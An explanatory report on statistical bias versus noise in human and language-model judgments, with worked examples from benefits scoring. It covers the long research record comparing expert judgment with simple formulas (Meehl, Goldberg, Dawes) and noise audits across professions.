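# Systematic Human Bias and Random AI Error: Who Should Check Whom

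## Two kinds of error and two roles

People and AI models now share many decisions that people used to make alone. When an official and a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers in words) both read the same application, the organisation has to decide which of them gives the verdict and which reviews it. Both make mistakes, which statisticians divide into bias, the average error over many cases, and noise, the unwanted scatter of judgments that ought to agree. According to a common view, human error is mostly bias and AI error is mostly noise, so each could catch what the other misses.

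Suppose a caseworker at a disability benefits agency scores each claimant's need for support from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the same claims from the same files. For a sample of claims, the agency has also established the correct scores through long investigations that it could never afford for every claim. In this sample, the caseworker's scores are 6 points too high on average, and her errors stay fairly close to that figure. The model's scores are only 1 point too high on average, but its errors vary much more in both directions.

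### The error equation

The error on a claim is the score given minus the correct score, and the bias is the average of those errors. Each single error is then the bias plus some deviation from it. Squaring the errors and averaging them produces the squared bias, the average squared deviation, and a cross term that vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

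where noise is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly the distance between a typical error and the average one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as a problem that everyone already takes seriously.

Suppose two claims both deserve a score of 50. The caseworker gives them 52 and 60, so her errors are 2 and 10. Her bias is 6, her noise is 4, and her mean squared error is 36 + 16 = 52. The model gives them 43 and 59, with errors of −7 and 9. Its bias is 1 and its noise 8, which makes 1 + 64 = 65. The model is nearly unbiased and is still the worse judge of a single claim. With a bias of 1, it would have to bring its noise down to about 7.1 to draw level. (Averaging several runs of the model can change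 this result, but only if its errors differ from run to run.)

Choosing to square the errors makes a 10-point error count 25 times as much as a 2-point error, and makes overpaying and underpaying by the same amount count equally. An agency that worries more about refusing people who qualify, or that uses the score only to approve or refuse applicants at a cut-off, might rank the two judges differently.

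Kahneman distinguishes statistical bias from psychological bias, which is a mental mechanism that pushes a person towards a certain mistake. Such a mechanism need not produce statistical bias. If a caseworker gives too much weight to whatever comes first in a file, and the order of its contents varies by chance, the resulting errors will be scattered.

Using the equation also requires a correct answer, which real agencies seldom have. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, came close to making the comparison above. They gave fictional descriptions of people with autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 35 Polish physicians and psychologists and to seven language models. The question, taken from Poland's disability boards, was whether the person needs constant or long-term care or assistance because of a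 significantly limited ability to live independently. Psychologists answered yes in 5.35 cases out of ten on average, physicians in 3.67 and the models in 3.57. Yet the physicians and psychologists had given similar ratings of how well these people functioned.

Interviews suggested that the gap came from different readings of "basic life needs". Most psychologists included emotional and communicative needs, whereas most physicians, and most of the models, applied a narrower reading limited to things like eating, dressing and moving about. The physicians and the models are biased against claimants if the broad reading is right, and the psychologists are biased in their favour if the narrow one is. The groups were small and the exact gap is uncertain, but even a larger sample could not show which group is in error until someone decides what the regulation means.

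### Level, stable pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split noise into three parts, according to where the variation comes from.

- *Level noise* is the difference between judges in how severe or lenient they are on average. One caseworker scores everybody a few points lower than her colleague does.
- *Stable pattern noise* comes from a judge's own lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. Two caseworkers may be equally generous overall, while one of them is reliably tougher on claimants with chronic pain and the other on claimants with depression.
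- *Occasion noise* is the variation that appears when the same judge meets the same case again, because of mood, fatigue or the file that came before.

Noise² is also a sum of squares, those of level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, illustrates stable pattern noise with a lenient criminal judge who becomes extremely severe when a repeat offender appears. Dhar also tried the remedies himself, grading 120 student projects twice to reduce his occasion noise and bringing in his grading assistant to reduce pattern noise. He needed both measures because a second reading by the same person does not remove that person's lasting reactions.

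Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors cared mainly about "system noise", the variability across individuals who do the same job, and less about variation within one person. But people who call an AI model's errors random usually mean the second kind, occasion noise, where the same prompt entered twice produces two different answers. A fixed formula has no occasion noise, which is one reason simple formulas have a long record of predicting better than experts. A language model that draws its answers partly at random does not automatically share that advantage.

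### Bias for one person, noise for the system

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what one averages over. Suppose the agency assigns claims at random to three caseworkers whose scores are, on average, 6 points too high, exactly right and 6 points too low. A claimant assigned to the harsh caseworker faces a bias of 6 points, and further readings by the same person will not remove it. Across the whole agency, the average error is zero, and the caseworkers' harshness and leniency count instead as level noise. The square of that noise is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24, so the level noise is about 4.9 points.

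Dhar's review gives an example of bias in which one judge grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. A few paragraphs later, it classifies such differences in average severity as level noise. Both labels are correct, because a prisoner faces only one judge, whose consistent severity or leniency acts as a bias, while the court system employs all the judges, so the differences among them are noise.

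Researchers draw the line between bias and noise differently, depending on the problem they study. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take the view of an organisation that wants consistent judgments, so they count any lasting difference between its judges as noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models chains of decisions in which the same evaluator may appear more than once. If one person interviews every applicant to a firm, that person's preferences push all of its hiring in one direction, and someone who judges at two stages of a selection brings the same preferences to both. Arbuzov therefore classes all of an evaluator's lasting tendencies as bias, and only what changes from one judgment to the next as noise.

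| Part of the error | Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein | Arbuzov |
|---|---|---|
| Average error common to all judges | Bias | Bias |
| One judge's general harshness or leniency | Level noise | Bias |
| One judge's lasting reactions to kinds of case | Stable pattern noise | Bias |
| Variation when one judge repeats a judgment | Occasion noise | Noise |

From here on, this report uses Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms. Bias is the average error over a stated class of cases, and lasting differences between judges are noise. The class must be stated because a change in staffing can turn one kind of error into the other. If the agency replaces its three caseworkers with a single model, level noise disappears because there is no second judge to differ from. Any lean the model has then becomes the agency's bias and applies to every claimant.

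### Scattered across cases, or different on each attempt

The claim that AI errors are random can mean that they follow no visible pattern across cases, or that the model gives a different answer when someone resubmits the same case. Evidence for one of these meanings does not support the other.

Suppose two models score two claims that again each deserve 50. Model A always gives the first claim 58 and the second 42. Model B gives either claim 58 half the time and 42 the other half. Both models have zero bias over the two claims and a mean squared error of 64, and a list of single verdicts from either would look equally erratic. But a claimant who asks for a rescore has an even chance of a different score from model B and will get the same wrong score from model A. Model A's error is stable pattern noise, and model B's is occasion noise.

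In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) based a measure on this distinction. They put each question to one unchanged model many times, usually at least 30, and computed bias and variance (the square of noise) for each question separately. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where the model never departs from its average behaviour, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. With squared errors, model A scores 0 and model B scores 1. Because bias is computed per question, model A's +8 and −8 both count as bias, even though they cancel over the two claims. Hägele and colleagues thus make the same distinction as Arbuzov. A low error-incoherence means only that a model's mistakes are repeatable, not that they all go in the same direction.

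A similar separation appears in *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability. The law requires the chance of an event to equal the weighted average of its chances under each possible circumstance. The test puts some items to a model in three wordings and describes each departure from the law as

r<sub>ik</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ik</sub>

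Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the part that stays with item i under every wording, and e<sub>ik</sub> is the part that changes with wording k. If μ<sub>i</sub> is about the same for every item, the model has a constant bias. If it varies between items, the errors look scattered but persist when the question is reworded. The measure captures only how consistent a model's answers are with each other, so a model could score well and still be wrong. Rewording is also a harder test than resubmission, because a model may give the same answer whenever it receives an identical file but change it when someone rephrases the request.

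Errors like model A's occur in practice. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each, with random variation switched on. They called an error self-consistent when all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong one. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, but errors that varied between attempts did.

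*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a study of homelessness services, found both sorts of inconsistency, in different tasks. In one task, eight models chose which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive help. Each model judged every pair ten times. When they had only the household data, the models seemed to lack a settled principle, favouring the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. Within a given pair, however, the ten runs mostly agreed. Neither household was the correct answer, so this finding is about consistency rather than error, but anyone who saw only one run per pair could easily have taken the behaviour for chance.

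In a separate task, Pokharel and colleagues had two small open models rank several hundred real households by vulnerability, and ran the procedure twice. The two rankings from the same model matched weakly, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each ranking used a random selection of about 40 percent of the possible pairs, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in which pairs were selected. Even so, a model's consistency on one task is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

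### Decider, checker and auditor

The *decider* gives the first verdict on a case, which need not be final. The *checker* reviews that verdict before it takes effect and can overturn it or refer it to someone else. An *auditor* reviews finished cases, usually a sample, to find out how often errors occur and in which direction. The auditor can get the system changed, but normally too late to help the individual claimant. A person or a machine can fill any of these roles.

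Nevada's employment agency was preparing in March 2026 to use a Google-run tool on appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. After a hearing, the tool reviews the documents and the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. A human referee must then approve the ruling, which can take another 10 to 30 minutes. Officials stress that the tool does not make the final decision. But in this report's terms, the tool is the decider and the referee becomes the checker, because the referee starts from the tool's ruling.

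Before launch, the agency also audited the tool by testing it on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the appeal documents, faults that the agency's director says staff have since fixed. The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90 percent of the rulings correct. Because this measure relies on the workers' own judgment, it would miss any bias they share with the tool. It also does not distinguish errors spread across all claimants from errors that always affect the same kind of claimant.

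Disagreement between the decider and the checker also does little to show which of them is wrong. If the errors of the caseworker and the model from the opening example are independent, her scores will exceed the model's by 5 points on average, but the gap will vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 9. When the two differ on a claim, the difference alone doesn't show whether it comes from her generosity or the model's random error. If she checks the model, she may bring her generosity into rulings that were sound, and if the model checks her, many of its objections will be noise.

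A judge with scattered errors can decide while one with a consistent lean checks, or they can swap roles. Which arrangement is better, and whether either helps, depends on how much of each judge's error is bias and how much is noise. Neither helps when both judges go wrong on the same cases. The common view that human error is systematic and AI error is random may be wrong.

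## Why simple formulas predict better than experts

Researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s, making this the longest-running comparison of human and mechanical judgment. The formulas are far simpler than a language model and often just add two or three numbers. In most of these studies, the formula predicted at least as well as the expert. The results fit poorly with the view that human error is systematic and machine error is random, because the experts were usually less consistent than the formulas.

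### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether predictions are better when a specialist combines the facts of a case mentally (clinical judgment) or when a fixed formula or rule combines them (mechanical prediction). A mechanical method always turns the same input into the same prediction, as Vrieze (2016) points out in his lecture notes, *Clinstix*. The facts can come from any source. Even an interviewer's impression of a prisoner can go into a formula if the interviewer records it as a number or category.

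*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the question to decisions with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data, such as predicting whether an applicant will do well at law school or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

The formulas could be very crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

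*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a typical contest between a formula and experts. Sarbin had a clerk predict the first-term grades of 162 University of Minnesota students by entering their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades using both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form filled in by the student, and an interview. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the clerk's predictions had a correlation with the actual grades of 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences were too small to be significant, but the extra information had not visibly improved the counsellors' predictions.

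Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. He was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from a serious mental illness, or success in training.

### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl later made the case for actuarial judgment with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust in a widely cited article in *Science* (1989). Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, returned to the rules for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should have the same data, and researchers should test the formula on cases they did not use to build it. An equation fitted to one group partly reflects chance features of that group, so it will look better there than elsewhere.

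Researchers have often broken the rule about equal data, usually by giving the expert more. This makes a win for the formula stronger evidence, but a win for the expert could be due to either better reasoning or the additional facts. In a 1989 study of critically ill patients, a specialist doctor predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgment at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues knew of no study that had given the expert less information than the formula, the one arrangement in which a win for the expert would be especially convincing.

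### The results since 1954

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour, 136 of them by Meehl's count. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical judgment was substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, neither had a clear lead, so experts often matched the formula, but each of their predictions cost much more. The pattern held for different tasks and kinds of judge, and the judges' experience made no difference.

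A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results. According to Recht, it covered 48 comparisons, of which 52 percent favoured statistical methods, 10 percent favoured clinical judgment and 38 percent showed comparable performance.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured how well each method's predictions correlated with what the employees or students later achieved.

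| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used, but the formula had the higher raw correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. Some of the formula's correlations come from weights fitted to the same people whose results they predict. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict better on either.

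A correlation shows how closely predictions rise and fall with outcomes. It stays the same if a judge adds 6 points to every score, so it is a poor way to detect bias. The caseworker from the previous section has a bias of 6 and a noise of 4, and the model has a bias of 1 and a noise of 8. If the correct scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors are unrelated to them, the caseworker's scores correlate at 0.93 with the correct ones and the model's at 0.78. A study that reported only correlations would rank her well ahead of the model without showing that her scores are 6 points too high on average.

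Studies that measured the size of errors could detect a consistent bias toward high or low predictions, and at least one did. Melton asked fourteen counsellors to predict the grades of 543 new students, and they predicted grades that were too high overall. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly better. This literature therefore does not show that human error is purely random, and most of its studies did not measure bias.

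### A model of the judge beats the judge

A formula built from past outcomes has an advantage over experts because it is fitted to the correct answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals had diagnosed each patient as either clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

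For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights, so the equation could only imitate the psychologist. Yet the typical equation had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the equation did better than the person it imitated.

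Goldberg's explanation was what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later called occasion noise, which can only lower a clinician's accuracy. The equation applies the clinician's general policy in the same way to every patient.

The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this argument exact. It treats a judge as someone who sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores, and it splits the judge's accuracy as follows:

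r<sub>a</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- r<sub>a</sub> is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- R<sub>s</sub> is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of the cues that best imitates them.
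- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as reality does.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is high if the judge notices real patterns that no weighted sum can express.

An equation that imitates the judge is perfectly consistent, so R<sub>s</sub> becomes 1. The whole second term then vanishes, and the equation's accuracy is simply G R<sub>e</sub>. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the equation's lead:

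G R<sub>e</sub> (1 − R<sub>s</sub>) − C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

The first part is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains through insight. For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's data, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> 0.77 and C 0.08. Inconsistency therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.07 and insight raised it by about 0.05, which left the equation ahead by a little under 0.03. These psychologists saw something their equations missed, but they applied their knowledge too inconsistently to predict as well as the equations did.

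R<sub>s</sub> can fall below 1 even without occasion noise, because a judge who reacts the same way every time to an unusual combination of scores also departs from a weighted sum. Dawes and colleagues therefore divide judgments into a random part, a part that a weighted sum can predict, and a repeatable remainder that might be called intuition. The random part is occasion noise. If the intuitive remainder differs from judge to judge and is unrelated to the truth, it is stable pattern noise. Dawes and colleagues report that, across studies, only the part that a weighted sum can predict is related to outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2008 review by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, in which values of C are typically zero or very small.

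Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation imitating the average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the scatter (R<sub>s</sub> rose to 0.89), so the equation had little left to remove, and it lost the group's insight. This is good evidence that an equation improves on a single judge by removing noise.

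Noise explains only part of the formula's advantage. A formula that simply added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the psychologists' averaged judgments. Averaging the judgments of 29 people cancels the errors that differ between them but leaves the ones they share, so the psychologists evidently had some of the same wrong ideas about what the scores meant. In these data, making the typical psychologist consistent added 0.03, and replacing the psychologist's weights with better ones added another 0.13.

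One published study seemed to contradict Goldberg. Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, and equations imitating them classified 72 percent correctly. Goldberg replied that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, which made them a poor fit for a weighted sum. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the equations did better than the officers they imitated. His reanalysis supports his original finding, but it also shows how much an equation's success can depend on preparing the data sensibly.

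### Crude weights and good ingredients

Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and asked whether the weights needed to imitate anyone. He called a formula *improper* if its weights come from some method other than optimal fitting. The simplest such method is to put all the cues on a common scale and weight them equally.

His main example was 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated some years after admission. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, although this figure comes from only 23 students because the committee's rating scale had changed. A properly fitted formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on cases not used to fit it. A formula that gave the same three factors equal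 weight reached 0.48.

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting also picks up chance features of the sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones. In his talk *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reported that even random weights outperformed human judges, and the equations that imitate them, as long as each weight had the right sign. That condition may explain why the psychologists' own weights did poorly in Goldberg's data, where the best simple formula subtracted two of the scores.

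People still have to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought experts did this well but were bad at combining the cues. His clearest evidence came from Hillel Einhorn's study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable. Pathologists rated each biopsy on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly. The pathologists had observed features that helped predict survival, and they lost that information when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

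The formula in Einhorn's study relied entirely on human observations, so "human against machine" here means comparing two ways of combining those observations. An agency could likewise keep its caseworkers to assess pain, mobility and memory one at a time, and use a formula only for the final score. The separate assessments would still be noisy, because a formula treats a careless rating the same as a careful one.

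### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself gave the standard example of a formula that omits a decisive fact. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so an actuarial table gives a 90 percent chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. The table still gives 90 percent because it has no entry for broken legs.

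Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things. He proposed recording every case in which the expert says "this one is different" and counting how often the expert is right. If the expert does worse than the formula on those cases, the organisation should ignore the objections. A broken leg is an easy case because it is rare, plain to see and almost decisive, unlike an interviewer's feeling that a prisoner has changed.

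Dawes once used his own colleagues to test whether it helps to look for exceptions to a formula. He had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores could have eliminated 55 percent of the applicants the Oregon committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. None of them was rated high enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one, somebody above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Since the cut-off was compared only with the committee's own decisions, the test shows that it saved work, but not that the committee was right to reject those people.

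Other researchers gave experts a formula's prediction and let them change it, so the experts were checking the formula. In Melton's study, counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Counsellors who were poor predictors became as good as the best ones when they could consult the actuarial table, but their changes still did not improve on the formula's predictions.

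Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen later ran a test with baseball awards. They told people, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew little about baseball chose correctly more often than people who knew a lot, apparently because they followed the rule more often. Both groups would have done better on average by following it every time. Goldberg had found the same with clinicians who received a simple rule for diagnosing psychosis. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had run such tests in only a few settings, and none of these experiments gave the checkers a decisive fact that the formula lacked. The experiments show what happens when checkers have roughly the same information as the formula and are free to overrule it.

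The lens model explains the result. If the intuitive part of an expert's judgment is unrelated to the outcome, adjustments based on it add error that the formula's prediction didn't have. A checker who knows facts the formula lacks, however, may improve the prediction. In a 1990 study of business forecasts, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended giving equal weight to a statistical model and a manager, because the managers had inside information. This fixed rule uses the manager's knowledge without letting the manager decide in each case how much it should count.

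### Objections and replies

Recht accepts the evidence and calls the contest "a rigged game". His argument begins with the decision to score predictions by their average success. Take all prisoners whose files contain identical data, and let q be the fraction who reoffend. If a method gives each of them the probability p, its average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is unavoidable, and the other is smallest when p equals q. The best possible prediction is therefore a rate, which is what an actuary calculates. Recht concludes that statistical rules beat experts almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by averages.

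The same algebra shows how much inconsistency adds to error. Suppose that 30 percent of the group reoffend. A formula that always gives 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21. A judge who gives 0.1 to half of them and 0.5 to the other half, for reasons unrelated to who reoffends, has the right average but an error of 0.25. The additional 0.04 is the variance of the judge's predictions. If the judge's predictions vary with something relevant that is missing from the file, the variation can lower the error instead, as in the broken-leg case.

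Recht's derivation proves less than his phrase suggests. It identifies the ideal prediction, but it does not guarantee that any actual formula comes close to it or that an expert cannot. Dawes did not take his equal weights from a table of rates, yet they predicted better than the committee, which is an empirical finding about human judgment.

His other objection concerns values. A doctor or trial judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares about their own case, not the average. Meehl had little patience with this sort of argument when the task was to predict. In 1986 he wrote that a warmer feeling was "a shabby excuse indeed" for using a less accurate and more expensive method. The two men are partly talking about different things. A parole decision involves both a prediction and a judgment about what the prisoner deserves, and Meehl's studies address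 only the prediction.

The evidence from medicine fits least well with the general claim that formulas beat experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. The reviewers think the differences between the two mostly reflect different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more people for tests will miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms, and whether that is better depends on how harmful each mistake is. The review weakens the claim that formulas usually do better at diagnosis, but does not show that doctors combine information better.

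Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included interviews. Many people expect the opposite, since a counsellor can pick up hints that no form records. Dawes and colleagues suggest turning the interviewer's impression into a number and including it in the formula. Researchers can then test whether the impression improves the predictions.

Critics can also find a fault in almost any single study. In one, clinicians predicted which psychiatric patients would become violent, and staff may then have prevented the violence that the clinicians had correctly foreseen. In another, Pennsylvania's parole interviewers rated prisoners' risks, but researchers could follow only those whom the board released. The interviewers' ratings had correlations of at most 0.06 with what happened in the following year, while a formula with three facts reached 0.22.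 Perhaps the interviewers had kept the worst risks in prison and so spoiled their own record. But the board released about 85 percent of the prisoners, which leaves limited room for that explanation. Dawes and colleagues add that critics need a new story for each study, whereas the formula's success needs only one. (The board was supposed to check the interviewers' recommendations. In 743 cases it departed from them once.)

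Another objection is that formulas are rigid while the world changes. Dawes and colleagues answer that users can update formulas from results, and that few clinicians follow their patients long enough to learn from their own mistakes. Kuncel and colleagues know of no case in which a change in a job turned a useful predictor into a harmful one. Recht is less confident that formulas will be kept up to date, and points to medical risk scores that stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. An outdated formula is particularly dangerous because it makes the same mistake about everyone it misjudges.

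The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that people often judge well with simple rules of thumb suited to their surroundings, which appears to conflict with the evidence that formulas predict better than experts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has wondered for two decades how to reconcile the two bodies of research, in his notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). Perhaps the experiments with experts were unnatural, or clinical work may lack the conditions in which rules of thumb succeed. Or clinicians may do about as well as a brain can with little time and information, and a formula does better. Shalizi says he cannot choose between these explanations.

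Part of the conflict disappears if we separate the rule from the person who applies it. A rule of thumb such as "follow the single best cue" is a very simple formula. If an organisation writes it down and applies it to every case, it becomes mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense. Gigerenzer's results then support Dawes's view that good predictions need few cues and no finely tuned weights. They conflict with Meehl's results only where people use such rules in their heads and still predict as well as the written version.

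### Where a language model fits

Meehl compared experts with formulas, and a language model resembles each in some respects. Like a formula, it is fixed software, unaffected by mood or fatigue. But if its answers to the same file vary from run to run, its predictions are not mechanical in Meehl's sense.

The record of formulas is therefore not evidence for replacing officials with a model whose errors vary at random. We can use the lens model to roughly estimate the loss of accuracy from such errors. Suppose a program used the weights of Goldberg's best simple formula, which had an accuracy of 0.44, but applied them only as consistently as the typical psychologist applied his, at 0.77. If its lapses were random, its accuracy would fall to 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. It would still beat the typical psychologist, at 0.28, because its weights are better, and it would roughly tie with the averaged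 judgments of the 29 psychologists.

An agency could also try the remedies for a noisy expert on such a model. It could average several of the model's answers to each file, or fit a weighted sum to the model's past scores and use that instead, as Goldberg did with the psychologists. Either step would reduce occasion noise but would not correct the errors that Tan and colleagues found models repeating in all 15 further attempts. Averaging likewise did not correct the misunderstandings of the MMPI that Goldberg's psychologists shared.

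Recht also mentions that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. In 1954, a person had to turn a patient's history into numbers before any formula could use it. An agency could have a model extract the separate facts from a claimant's file, have a caseworker check them against the documents, and use a fixed formula to calculate the score. The formula, rather than the model or the caseworker, would weigh the facts, a task Dawes found people do poorly. Success would depend on how accurately the model reads the files. Studies of formulas don't test this, because people prepared the data.

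## How much human error and AI error is random

The studies that compared experts with formulas showed that the experts were inconsistent, but most did not measure whether the experts also erred in one direction. Other studies, which measure noise or bias directly in people and in language models, give little support to the idea that people err systematically and models randomly.

### Noise audits

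In a noise audit, several judges assess the same case and researchers compare the answers. *Noise* describes one at an insurance company. The median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing an identical policy and 43 percent between claims adjusters valuing an identical claim, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Asked how much experts' judgments would vary, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10 percent.

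Each of these percentages is the gap between two judgments divided by their average, as Jason Collins explains in a blog post also called *Noise*. If one underwriter asks $1,000 and another asks $1,760, the $760 gap is 55 percent of the $1,380 average. Collins also describes audits at two financial firms, where judgments differed by an average of 48 percent at one and 60 percent at the other. Experience did not appear to reduce the noise.

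An audit of this kind is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but for the same reason it cannot detect bias. If every underwriter charged a fifth too much, the 55 percent figure would not change.

The gap between two underwriters mixes level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Collins also cites a study of occasion noise alone, in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice. Their first and second ratings correlated at 0.63, so if the two sets were equally spread out, about 37 percent of their variation was occasion noise. Software developers who estimated the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71 percent.

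Fingerprint examiners also sometimes change their conclusions about the same prints. Kahneman told The Conversation that such a change is noise if the examiner has only the print to go on, but bias if the examiner has since heard that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere.

Criminal sentencing is the best-known case of noise between judges. Depending on the judge, a convicted heroin dealer in the United States could receive from one to 10 years in prison, and a bank robber from five to 18. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders, and they all agreed on prison in only three cases.

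Congress responded in 1984 with a law that led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and the variation in sentences dropped significantly. After the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, the variation doubled. The variation changed when the rules did, which suggests that much of it came from the judges and not from differences between the crimes.

### Committees and forecasters

Averaging several people's judgments should remove some of this noise, but a committee can still be noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that 49.5 percent of the papers accepted by one committee in 2014 were rejected by the other, and 50.6 percent in 2021. The committees still did much better than chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have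 rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted.

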